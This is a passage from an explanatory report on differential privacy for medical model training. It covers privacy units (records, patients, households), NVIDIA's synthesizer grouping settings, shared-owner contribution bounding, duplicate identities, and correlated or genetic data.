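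The medical experiment by Koskela and colleagues supports their caution, although it did not measure forgetting directly. They trained a network to recognise 25 acute conditions from intensive-care records and began filtering after 50 passes through the data, at ε = 2.75. With well-tuned settings, most records were close to the limit by then, and the extra passes barely improved AUC. The filter mainly helped when the clipping norm was badly chosen, for example five times too large.

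Filtering also widened the gaps between patient groups. Koskela and colleagues compared patients with and without pneumonia, with and without a heart attack, and with none of the conditions. After filtering started, the error fell for the group the model already predicted best and rose for the others. Most records still in use had small gradients because the model already handled them well, so it learned little about the difficult cases from later training.

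Filters also need careful accounting when training samples its data. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) proves that a filter that adds up exact losses and stops at the budget is guaranteed to cause no extra privacy loss only if the steps can be ranked, so that of any two steps one is at least as revealing as the other to every attacker. Steps that add Gaussian noise on the full dataset can be ranked, because a larger shift in the output is always more revealing. Steps that sample records at random generally cannot, because neither a small chance of a large exposure nor a large chance of a small one is more revealing to every attacker.

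### When one person's risk depends on other people's budgets

This lack of an ordering also causes a problem for the sampling version of individual budgets. A pair (ε, δ) is only one point on a training procedure's privacy curve, so two procedures can share that point and still differ in how much a typical attacker learns.

Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that, in the sampling version, other people's budgets determine which of these procedures a person gets. If many people ask for stricter protection, the program samples their records less often, so it has to sample everyone else's more often to keep the batches the same size. It also raises the shared noise, so that a person who accepted ε = 8 still has ε = 8 at the chosen δ. That person's record is now used in more steps, each with more noise. The stated guarantee is unchanged, but an ordinary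 attacker can learn more from many weak exposures than from a few strong ones.

They measured the risk by the attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In a calculation for 50,000 records, with an average batch of 128 and five passes through the data, the maximum advantage against a person with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹² ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on everyone else's budgets. This whole range is within the guarantee, because ε = 8 alone permits an advantage of up to 0.999.

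Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues also found the effect in trained models. They gave each record in a dataset one of two budgets and trained 512 models for the attack. In nine of ten test settings, which included images of skin lesions, records in both groups became significantly easier to detect as the share with the stricter budget grew.

They then simulated an attack on a dataset of credit card customers. The attacker kept one target's budget at ε = 32 and lowered everyone else's to as little as 4. This made 62% of the 1,000 targets easier to detect, without violating anyone's guarantee. The setup favoured a large effect, because the attacker controlled all the other budgets and the experimenters chose a very small δ to make the differences easier to measure. In another calculation, with δ = 0.001 and smaller budgets, the advantage varied by only 0.07, compared with 0.16 at δ = 10⁻¹².

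*Your Privacy Depends on Others* proposes adding a third number to the guarantee to limit how far a person's whole curve can be from the curve of ordinary private training with the same ε and δ. If a planned training run exceeds the limit, the hospital can add public data to even out the budgets or switch to the clipping version. With clipping, the ratio of noise to a record's norm depends only on that record's own budget, so in theory other people's budgets don't affect the curve. In the tests they did affect it, but the effect was about a tenth as large as with sampling.

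The paper does not consider patients who have several records and equal total budgets, so applying its findings to the X-ray method requires inference. If every patient has ε = 8, nobody can put others at risk by asking for a stricter budget. But the image budgets still differ, and the sampling version sets one noise level for all of them, so a patient's curve could depend on how many images other patients have. This dependence would probably be weak under exact accounting, because under the B/N rule each patient's average number of images in a batch depends only on the batch size and the number of patients. It could be stronger with the general formula that Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues used, but nobody seems to have measured it. The clipping version largely avoids this dependence and performed about as well on CheXpert.

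## Deciding which records belong to which person

Every method for protecting whole patients, whether it caps their records or divides the privacy budget, relies on a list that assigns each record to a person. The datasets used in the experiments on heart tracings, skin images and X-rays already had this list as a column. A hospital has to build it, and the stated ε is wrong for any patient whose records the list assigns incorrectly.

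### One setting in NVIDIA's synthesizer

NVIDIA's NeMo Safe Synthesizer makes artificial versions of sensitive tables by fine-tuning a language model on a table's rows and then generating new rows from the model. Differential privacy is off by default. Switching it on gives record-level protection, with ε = 8 unless the user chooses another value. To protect patients, a hospital also has to set `group_training_examples_by` to the column that identifies the patient, such as `patient_id`. According to NVIDIA's *Data Synthesis*, the guarantee then covers whole groups of rows. NVIDIA calls this group-level privacy, but it is patient-level protection, which is stronger than the guarantee for k records that follows from group privacy.

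According to NVIDIA's *Training Example Assembly*, grouping collects all rows with the same patient_id, in date order if the user names a date column, and joins them into one text sequence. That sequence is one training example, so the program clips one gradient per patient. As in whole-patient clipping, no patient can change the sum of clipped gradients by more than C. But here the model reads a patient's admissions one after another, so it can also learn how one leads to the next.

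This works only if each patient supplies exactly one example and each example holds exactly one patient. Without privacy, the program packs up to ten groups into an example to save space. With privacy on, NVIDIA's *parameters* module sets that limit to one and stops with an error if the user asks for more. Because the program fills examples in order, removing one patient from packed examples would shift many later patients into different examples, so two datasets that differ by one patient would differ in many examples.

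The software does not limit the number of rows per patient, and the privacy guarantee does not require it to. But each patient's rows must together fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The default model's window holds 12,288 tokens (pieces of words), or about 600 rows at the 20 tokens per row in NVIDIA's worked example. A hospital table with many columns might need 500 tokens per row, which leaves room for about 24 rows. If any patient's rows exceed the window, the job stops before training starts, and the hospital has to enlarge the window or shorten the longest histories, which will often belong to the sickest patients.

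The automatic setting for δ is 1/n^1.2. NVIDIA's reference page for the privacy settings defines n as the number of training records and gives no separate rule for grouped data. Under patient-level protection, n should be the number of patients. For 50,000 admissions from 5,000 patients, counting admissions gives a δ of 0.0000023 and counting patients gives 0.000036. Both are below 1 divided by the number of patients, or 0.0002. If the software still counts records when grouping is on, patients get a slightly stronger guarantee than they need, and training adds slightly more noise.

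The greater danger is that a hospital leaves the grouping option unset. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy Tutorial* recommends grouping whenever several records belong to one person, such as patient visits. But NVIDIA's *Running Safe Synthesizer* recommends it when the rows have a natural order, and says shuffled single rows are usually enough otherwise. That advice is about output quality, and a hospital that followed it with differential privacy turned on would protect only individual rows. At ε = 8 per row, the guarantee for a patient with ten unordered test results would weaken to ε = 80.

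By default, the pipeline also replaces personal details with invented ones before training. It groups records after this step, so a hospital should check that the patient identifier is either left unchanged or replaced with the same value in all of a patient's rows. Otherwise the pipeline could count one patient as several.

### When one admission becomes several sequences

The synthesizer has a third mode for time series, which NVIDIA marks as experimental. It keeps each patient's rows in order and never mixes patients, but a history too long for one example continues in the next.

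| Mode | One training example holds | What one clipped gradient covers |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with privacy on | One row | The row |
| Grouped | All of one patient's rows | The patient |
| Time series | A stretch of one patient's rows | The stretch |

Suppose a patient spends two weeks in intensive care with one row of readings per hour, for a total of 336 rows of 60 tokens each. The program fills each example to a random level between 70% and 100% of the available space, or 142 to 203 rows, so it splits this admission into two or three examples. It clips each example's gradient separately, so a patient with three examples can move the sum by up to 3C. A guarantee of ε = 8 per example is then ε = 24 for the admission, even though the hospital named the right patient column.

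The same thing happens whenever a program cuts a long record to fit a model. A discharge summary of 4,000 tokens becomes eight examples for a model that reads 512 at a time. Johansson and colleagues cut one minute of brain-wave recording into 14,881 windows. An accounting program counts the examples that the training program clips, without information about which came from the same hospital stay.

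When a hospital splits admissions into pieces, it can either combine the gradients of all the pieces before clipping or count pieces instead of admissions in the cap. If it counts pieces, and a patient can have up to three admissions of up to eight pieces each, the group privacy calculation has to use k = 24.

### What published guarantees cover

*PrivMedChat*, the medical dialogue model whose default unit is one training example, shows how far a headline ε can be from the guarantee for a person. It uses private data in three stages:

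- fine-tuning on 174,957 examples of patients' messages and doctors' answers
- training a second model to score answers, on 27,410 pairs of a better and a worse answer
- adjusting the chat model to score well, on 25,968 prompts

The accounting table lists ε = 1 for each of the three stages, although the total budget is also ε = 1. The prompts in the last stage come from the same dialogues as the data in the other two, so the three values add up to 3 under the paper's formula. The δ of 0.00001 is also larger than one divided by the number of fine-tuning examples (0.0000057).

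A conversation usually has several turns, so it can supply several training records. If one conversation supplied four fine-tuning examples, one pair of answers and one prompt, each with an ε of 1, the conversation's ε would be 6, ignoring δ. A patient who had three such conversations would have an ε of 18.

The project used conversation identifiers to keep each conversation entirely in either the training or the test data, so it had the information needed to protect whole conversations. The paper calls protection for a whole session or patient a direct extension, and expects it to require more noise or fewer training steps. That seems right for sessions, but protecting patients would be harder because a de-identification tool had already removed the email addresses, phone numbers and signatures that could show that two conversations came from the same person.

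The paper's membership attacks do not show whether the larger privacy unit matters, because they did little better than chance even against a model fine-tuned without privacy. The AUC for that model was at most 0.55, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for the private models.

In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues). NIST's glossary, in an entry adapted from that guide, calls record-level protection *event-level privacy*, in which neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, Captain Compliance's summary for businesses, the guide arranges the components of a meaningful guarantee in a pyramid that includes the privacy unit and parameters such as ε and δ. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* treats the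 choice of unit as at least as important as the choice of ε and δ, and warns that the unit in real deployments may not correspond to a person.

By these standards, a hospital that reports ε = 8 for a table of admissions has to add that the unit is one admission.

### Records with several owners

Some records belong to more than one person, however good the identifiers are. A note about a birth contains health information about both the mother and the child. An email wishing someone a good recovery from surgery is sensitive for the recipient, but a dataset would normally file it under the sender.

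*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) extends patient-level protection to such records. The data holder assigns each record a list of owners. For email, Ganesh and colleagues list the sender and every recipient. Two datasets are neighbours if their records have the same owners and differ only in the content of those that list one particular person. They call the resulting guarantee fixed-graph differential privacy. Under this guarantee, the trained model would be nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email that Alice sent or received.

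Whole-patient clipping does not carry over to records that belong to more than one person. If the birth note is part of both the mother's sum and the child's, changing the mother's data changes both sums, and someone who shares records with ten people can affect eleven sums. Ganesh and colleagues therefore cap the number of records per person, clip each record separately and use the accounting for k records.

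Shared records also make capping harder. When every record has one owner, a hospital can choose each patient's records independently, but when patients share records, the choices depend on one another. For example, removing the mother from the data would also remove the birth note, which would free a place under the child's cap. The program might fill that place with a record the child shares with a sibling, which could push out one of the sibling's records.

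Node privacy, a stronger definition, would cover these knock-on effects by comparing the data with and without a person and all their records. Ganesh and colleagues did not use it because the known methods are too slow even for small models. Fixed-graph privacy avoids these effects by keeping the owner lists the same in both datasets.

Fixed-graph privacy protects what a person's records contain, but formally it does not hide that the person is in the data. This matters for data like that used to train the immunotherapy model that Knolle and colleagues discuss, where being in the dataset reveals a cancer diagnosis. Ganesh and colleagues think a practical attack exploiting this gap is quite unlikely. Their program chooses records without using their contents and trains without using the owner lists, so only a connection between the contents and the lists could leak anything further. The only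 counterexamples they know are extremely brittle, but they leave open whether realistic data allows an attack.

### Choosing the records

The contribution-bounding problem is to choose as many records as possible without including more than k owned by any one person. Ganesh and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even when k is 1 and no record has more than three owners, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

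Their practical method is a greedy algorithm that sorts the records by number of owners, fewest first, and goes through them once, keeping each record unless one of its owners already has k kept records.

In an invented example, Maria, her newborn son Leo and her older daughter Nora have five records in total, and the cap is two per person.

| Record, in sorted order | Owners | Decision | Maria, Leo, Nora now have |
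|---|---|---|---|
| Birth note | Maria, Leo | Keep | 1, 1, 0 |
| Discharge letter | Maria, Leo | Keep | 2, 2, 0 |
| Allergy clinic letter | Maria, Nora | Drop, Maria is full | 2, 2, 0 |
| Note on a shared infection | Leo, Nora | Drop, Leo is full | 2, 2, 0 |
| Genetic report | All three | Drop | 2, 2, 0 |

The program keeps two records, neither of them Nora's. If it had dropped the discharge letter, it could have kept the allergy letter and the infection note, and each of the three people would have had two records. No selection can keep more than three records, because the family has six places and each record takes up at least two.

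On real data, the greedy method came much closer to the best selection. Ganesh and colleagues tested it on 1.9 million abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, treating each paper's authors as the owners of its abstract. They compared the method with an exact solver, which finished only for caps of two and three.

| Cap per author | Greedy selection | Best selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 |
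| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 |

In both cases, the greedy method kept nearly 99% of the largest possible number of abstracts. Using its selection instead of the best one raised the noise by at most 1.25% and the model's error on test data by at most 0.25%. The cap itself had a much larger effect, discarding about 78% of the 1.7 million training abstracts when set to two and about 72% when set to three.

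### Copies and joint records

Ganesh and colleagues also tried making further passes to add second and third copies of a record, as long as all its owners were still below the cap. A larger training set lowers the sampling rate, which reduces the noise. With a cap of three, the copies raised the number of training examples from 475,831 to 651,409. The model was better with copies at every ε and every cap they tried. In a simpler test with artificial data, copies helped only under strict guarantees, up to an ε of about 1 or 2. At looser guarantees there was less noise to remove, and the repetition did more harm than good.

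Once the exact solver could use copies, models trained on its selection did worse than those trained on the greedy selection. At a cap of three, it found 692,943 examples, but only 231,429 were distinct, because copying single-author papers is the easiest way to raise the count.

Another drawback of sorting by number of owners is that it drops joint records first. To measure the effect, Ganesh and colleagues also trained on a random selection of the same size with the same noise. The random selection ignores the cap, so it has no valid guarantee for each person. The greedy selection gave a clearly worse model, by about as much as cutting ε by a factor of 1.4 or more. Abstracts with many authors were better training material than those with few.

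Alternating between records with few and many owners never helped on the abstracts, because the training set shrank and the noise rose. On the artificial data, a moderate amount of alternation improved accuracy. For a hospital, the result will probably depend on the model's purpose. If the model is about newborns, most of the useful notes may also belong to a mother, and the greedy method would discard many of them while keeping the mothers' unrelated visits.

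The language model in these tests was very small, and the ε values, from 4 to 64, are useful only for comparing methods. Ganesh and colleagues calculated the noise for much larger batches than they trained with. This shortcut is common in research, but it understates the true ε.

### Agreement in rounds

The greedy method handles one record at a time, and each decision depends on all the earlier ones, so it is slow on very large datasets. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* offers a version that many computers can run in parallel. It puts all records in one random order, which everyone shares, and then works in rounds:

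1. Each person with room left proposes as many of their records as they have free places, taking them in the shared order.
2. The program keeps every record that all of its owners proposed in this round.
3. If a person has reached the cap, the program removes all their other records from consideration.

Suppose the random order for the family is infection note, birth note, genetic report, allergy letter, discharge letter. In the first round, Maria proposes the birth note and the genetic report, Leo the infection note and the birth note, and Nora the infection note and the genetic report. The program keeps the infection note and the birth note because all their owners proposed them, but Leo did not propose the genetic report. Leo now has two records, so the program drops the genetic report and the discharge letter. In the second round, Maria and Nora can each take one more record, and both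 propose the allergy letter, so the program keeps it. The program has now kept three records, the most possible, though another random order could have led to two.

Nobody can exceed the cap, because people never propose more records than they have room for. Each round keeps at least one record as long as any are left, because everyone uses the same order and the first remaining record is at the top of all its owners' lists. If Maria and Leo ranked their records differently, they might never propose the same one.

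The method also accepts other orders, such as by a weight attached to each record, but a hospital has to choose the order carefully. When each record has one owner, a rule such as keeping each patient's longest notes doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it affects only that patient's records. When patients share records, the length of one of Maria's notes could determine which of Nora's records the program keeps. So the guarantee for a fixed set of owners requires a selection that doesn't depend on the records' content.

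The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how many records the parallel version keeps compared with the greedy one.

### Missing identifiers and duplicate patients

Ganesh and colleagues assume that the owner lists are readily available, as they are for email. For data without such lists, such as photographs that would first need face recognition, they suggest assuming that nobody contributes more than a certain number of records, or going back to one owner per record. They do not work out either option.

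In medical data, a patient can end up with two identities after a name change, a typing error at registration, or a merger of two hospitals' systems. With whole-patient clipping, the program then treats one person as two, samples them separately and allows each a contribution of up to length C. The guarantee still holds for each identity, but the person's overall guarantee has to come from group privacy across identities. The table gives rough Gaussian estimates for a stated guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 0.000001, with δ held fixed.

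| Identities of one person | ε for the person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | about 19 |
| 3 | about 32 |

A cap fails in the same way, because each identity gets its own allowance, even if that is a single record.

Treating each record with no identifier as a separate patient is common, but it weakens the privacy guarantee. Someone with one identified history and three unidentified records then counts as four people. If the hospital can't find out whose records they are, it has to discard them to preserve the guarantee for each patient's full history.

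A hospital can look for duplicates by comparing names, dates of birth and addresses, or by comparing the records themselves. Networks like the one Packhäuser and colleagues trained to match chest X-rays could find many duplicates but would miss some, especially when the two images were taken years apart.

Merging every doubtful pair can weaken the privacy guarantee. Suppose the program files Ben's records under Anna's identity and clips the sum of their gradients once, to norm C. Without Anna, the clipped sum would contain only Ben's gradients and might point in the opposite direction. Her presence can therefore change the total by up to 2C, the same worst case as for a person with two identities. Such a reversal is unlikely in practice, but the guarantee has to cover it.

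Lists of owners are a better way to handle doubt about whose record it is, although Ganesh and colleagues do not propose this use. If a scan belongs to either Anna or Ben, the hospital can name both as owners and count the scan against both caps. The true owner then has at most k records in the training set, but the scan also uses up a place under the other person's cap.

If a dataset has no identifiers, a hospital can still train with record-level DP-SGD and use the mixture calculation to publish ε for one record, two records, three records and so on. Each figure holds for any group of that many records, so errors in identity cannot make it false. But the hospital cannot tell which figure applies to a given patient, or promise that the figure for three records covers anyone.

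## When different people's records are correlated

Even when a hospital knows exactly which records belong to each patient, other people's records can reveal a patient's illness. If three members of a household have measles, the fourth probably has it too. Patient-level protection limits what a patient's own records add to a model, but it does not prevent this kind of inference. Researchers have disagreed since 2011 about whether this is a flaw.

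### A household of four

A published count is simpler than a trained model and shows the same effect. Suppose Dan lives with his wife and two children, and each of the four has one record. The hospital publishes the number of infected patients, plus random Laplace noise with an average size of 1, which gives each person a guarantee of ε = 1. An attacker who knows the infection status of everyone outside the household can subtract those cases, leaving the household's count plus the noise.

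If the infection always spreads to the whole household, the count is 0 or 4. A remaining figure of 4 or more is then e⁴ (about 55) times as likely if all four are ill as if none are. An attacker who started from even odds can become 98% sure that Dan is ill, although ε = 1 seems to limit this certainty to 73%.

Most infections spread less reliably. Suppose each of the other three has a 50% chance of infection if Dan is ill and a 10% chance if he is not. The largest possible ratio is then

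e · ((0.5 + 0.5e) / (0.9 + 0.1e))³ ≈ 10.9.

| How the infection spreads | Largest ratio | Corresponding ε | Attacker's certainty at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between members | 2.7 | 1 | 73% |
| 50% chance if Dan is ill, 10% if not | 10.9 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Everyone or nobody | 54.6 | 4 | 98% |

Group privacy for four records already allows a ratio of e⁴, so no pattern of infection within the household can push the ratio higher.

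If Dan withdraws his record, the count in the last case is 0 or 3, and the attacker can still become 95% sure that he is ill, because most of the evidence about him comes from his family's records.

### The objection to differential privacy

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part in the process that produced the data. Their examples include a contagious disease in a family and a social network where Bob introduces Alice to Charlie, who then form a link. Deleting Bob's entry and all his links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which is evidence that he took part. They concluded that a single record can contain all the evidence about a person only if the records are independent, and offered independence as a rule of thumb for when differential privacy is suitable.

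Free-lunch privacy applies the e^ε limit to any two datasets, however much they differ. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that this limits the leakage about each entry whatever the correlations. But a dataset of 10,000 infected patients would have to give nearly the same results as one with no infections, so at ε = 1 the noise in a count of infections would be about as large as the number of patients.

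*Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) gives a smaller example with two people's values, each between 0 and 1. The second value is half the first plus a random amount. If the first value rises from 0 to 1, the sum rises by 1 directly and by another 0.5 through the second person. Noise chosen to guarantee ε therefore guarantees only 1.5ε against someone who knows about the connection.

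They also attacked real data from 6,969 users of the location-sharing service Gowalla. They grouped the users by the places they visited, added noise to the group centres, and tried to infer where each person went. An attacker who knew which users were friends and had half of the other users' data learned more than an attacker who had all of the other users' data but ignored friendships. The measured leakage exceeded the limit that Liu and colleagues had proved for attackers who treat people as independent.

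That comparison overstates what the published results revealed. The leakage was measured against what an attacker would believe without using friendships, so it also included what the attacker learned from friends' locations alone. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, questioned this in the comments on a blog post by Mittal. Liu replied that the leakage is above zero even at ε = 0, when the published results contain no information about anyone.

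### Definitions that include the correlation

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a more flexible definition, Pufferfish, in 2012. As *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes it, the data holder specifies three things:

- the secrets, such as "Dan is ill" and "Dan is healthy"
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart
- a set of probability distributions that could have produced the data, including the correlations between people

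For each distribution and each pair of secrets, any result must be at most e^ε times as likely under one secret as under the other. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets cover everything in a person's record and different people's records are independent under every distribution.

For the household, Pufferfish needs more noise than ordinary differential privacy but less than protecting the four people as one unit:

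| What the guarantee of ε = 1 covers | Assumption about the household | Average noise in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's own record | None | 1 |
| Dan's illness, with Pufferfish | 50% chance of infection if Dan is ill, 10% if not | 2.3 |
| All four records together | None | 4 |

The saving depends on the assumed infection rates. If the infection always reaches everyone, the privacy guarantee from the Pufferfish noise weakens to ε = 1.7. The hospital can guard against this by adding more distributions to its set, but each one can increase the noise.

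Bayesian differential privacy, proposed by Yang and colleagues in 2015, instead varies how many of the other records the attacker knows. An attacker who knows less can learn more from the results. If the infection reaches everyone in Dan's family or nobody, someone who knows his relatives' status learns nothing about Dan from the count, but someone who knows nothing about the family can go from even odds to 98% confidence about his status.

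*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) states a version for an attacker who knows no records, and requires it to hold for every possible distribution. Taken literally, that is as strict as free-lunch privacy, because in one of those distributions everybody's status matches Dan's. A usable version has to rule out some correlations, and choosing which ones is also a problem in Pufferfish.

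Liu and colleagues proposed a third definition, dependent differential privacy, which scales the noise by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one record depends on another. In their two-person example, the noise grows by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2 for treating the pair as one unit. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal notes that the data holder and the attacker must both know the coefficient exactly, and that the method covers only correlations between pairs. An error in the coefficient is safe only if it is an overestimate.

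A more serious drawback for model training is that Pufferfish guarantees do not always compose. Private training relies on composition, the rule that privacy losses add up predictably over thousands of steps. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, point out that an algorithm can leak nothing when run once and reveal the whole dataset when run again.

Suppose only Dan's test result is secret, and a stranger's result is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever Dan's is. The hospital first publishes whether the two results match, then publishes the stranger's result. Neither release alone reveals anything about Dan's result, but together they reveal it. Ordinary differential privacy forbids the first release because it contains no noise of its own.

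Bai and colleagues prove which extra conditions make Pufferfish losses add up. These conditions are inequalities like those of differential privacy. The paper also shows how to convert many existing private algorithms into Pufferfish algorithms that compose, and builds some for Markov chains, sequences in which each value depends only on the one before. This removes one obstacle to using Pufferfish, but a hospital would still have to describe how its patients' records are correlated.

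### What taking part changes

Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from including a person's data, and its inventors never promised to prevent every inference about that person. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study would have found this with or without her data, and the finding may also help her if it persuades her to stop smoking.

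Tschantz and colleagues make this precise by separating what an attacker sees from what a person's data causes. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect her own answer and, through Byron's genes, his answer too. An observer who learns Ada's status therefore learns something about both answers, which can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Changing only Ada's answer leaves Byron's as it was, and changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

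They write this with the *do* notation from the study of causation. do(Dᵢ = d) means setting person i's data to d from outside, without changing anyone else's. For every population, every possible result o and any two values d and d′,

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)].

Ordinary ε-differential privacy is equivalent to requiring that, for every population distribution, setting one person's record Dᵢ to d instead of d′, without changing anyone else's record, changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This equivalence does not assume that people's records are independent. The bound can fail if an observer instead learns that Dᵢ = d, because that also carries information about relatives.

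In the household example, the odds that Dan is ill can rise to 54.6 to 1 with his record in the data and to 20.1 to 1 without it. These odds differ by a factor of e, the most that ε = 1 allows, so the guarantee holds even though his illness can be inferred with high confidence in both cases.

This reply correctly describes what differential privacy guarantees, and the guarantee has the practical advantage of holding even if the hospital misjudges how an infection spreads. A guarantee against all inference would also prevent research, and Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can provide one against an attacker with arbitrary background knowledge. Kifer and Machanavajjhala drew the opposite lesson from the same mathematics, writing that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". The two sides mean different things by privacy. Mittal argues that people may expect the stronger kind,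 and that engineers who apply differential privacy without considering correlation will disappoint them. So a hospital can tell patients that taking part changes little, but not that nobody will be able to infer their illness from the model.

The causal argument is weaker for decisions that people make together. A parent who enrols herself and two children makes one choice about three people's records, and the effect of that choice can reach 3ε.

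McSherry called the stronger aim "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) pursue it for deletion requests in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*. Their method chooses which other samples the data holder must hide so that the rest reveal little about the deleted one. In their worked example, ten yes-or-no samples form a chain and "yes" is rare. Their probabilities make a "yes" right after the deleted sample 20 times as likely if the deleted sample was "yes" as if it was "no", but a "yes" three places after it only about 1.6 times as likely. At moderate ε the method always hides a "yes" next to the deleted sample, and sometimes hides a "no" there too, so that hiding a sample does not reveal that it was "yes". The method assumes that everyone knows how the chain behaves.

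### Why the reply does not excuse record-level protection

The same reply does not justify record-level protection for a patient with ten admissions. A hospital might argue that the admissions are correlated, and that differential privacy never promised to hide what correlated records reveal. But the reply works for Dan because his wife's and children's records would still be in the data if he had not taken part, whereas all ten admissions would be gone if the patient had not.

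Dwork describes each row of a database as a different individual's data, and states the promise of differential privacy in terms of a participant removing "her data". For a patient with ten admissions, that means removing ten rows. Under a record-level guarantee of ε = 1, this patient's decision to take part can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁰, compared with at most e for a patient with one admission. Reading differential privacy as a limit on the effect of a person's decision to take part therefore supports patient-level protection and counts against presenting a record-level guarantee as protection for a person.

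Record-level protection is still relevant to a patient who is content to share nine admissions but wants to leave out a psychiatric one, because the record-level ε bounds how much leaving out that one record would change the distribution of trained models.

### A family as the privacy unit

A hospital that wants to protect households can make the household its privacy unit. By group privacy, protecting a household of four with one record each takes roughly four times the noise needed to protect one person at the same ε.

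Whole-patient clipping extends to households by clipping one summed gradient for each family, but this still increases the noise relative to the signal. Suppose 50,000 patients live in 12,500 households, and each training step samples 500 patients, or 1%. Sampling 500 households instead raises the rate to 4%, so the noise multiplier has to be about four times as large when the noise is high. Sampling 125 households keeps the rate at 1% and the multiplier unchanged, but the step adds up only 125 clipped vectors, so the noise per vector is again four times as large. A household's combined gradient carries more information than one person's if its members' records differ, which offsets part of the added noise.

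Tschantz and colleagues argue that ε for a family may need to count some effects twice. In their example, Ada's status has an effect of up to 2ε, partly through Byron's answer, and Byron's status has an effect of up to ε. Group privacy gives the pair 2ε, but Tschantz and colleagues prefer the total of 3ε because Ada and Byron are separate people who each lose some privacy.

The hospital also has to decide whose records to protect as one group. Its records may show who shares an address, but infections also spread through schools and workplaces. Protecting a class of 30 pupils as one unit would take about 30 times as much noise as protecting each pupil separately. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* notes that treating a correlated group as a single entry works, but the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows.

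### Genetic data

Genetic data is the hardest case because inheritance links relatives permanently, wherever they live. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a certain rare variant. The table shows how Dan's chance of carrying it changes when an attacker learns that one relative does:

| Relative known to carry the variant | Dan's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Parent, child, brother or sister | about 50% |
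| Grandparent, aunt or uncle | about 25% |
| First cousin | about 12.5% |

No single definition of the family works as the privacy unit. A unit of parents and children leaves out cousins, who can still raise Dan's chance more than a hundredfold, while one that includes every relative could cover much of a small town.

Pufferfish suits genetics better than infection in one respect, because the rules of inheritance are well known. A hospital would still need to know who is related to whom. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples* (2020) showed that an attacker can use family members' genomes to infer a person's genetic data from differentially private answers. Its method accounts for family links and achieved up to 50% better privacy than standard methods in its tests, which covered published statistics about genomes, not trained models.

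Mittal used genetics to argue against McSherry, noting that removing his own genome from a database may not protect him if a close relative's is still there. McSherry agreed, but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep their own genome secret. A hospital could avoid that conflict by making the family its privacy unit, since nobody would have to withdraw, but the model would be less accurate for every patient.

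Relatives' privacy is already at issue when a participant gives consent, before any training starts. *My sister's keeper?* (2008), a study of what one person's genome reveals about a brother or sister, suggests that participants may want to limit the effect on their relatives, or that researchers may ask them to talk to particular relatives first. It also notes that the US law against genetic discrimination, passed that year, deals with employers and insurers, but genetic testing could still affect the price of life, disability and long-term care insurance.
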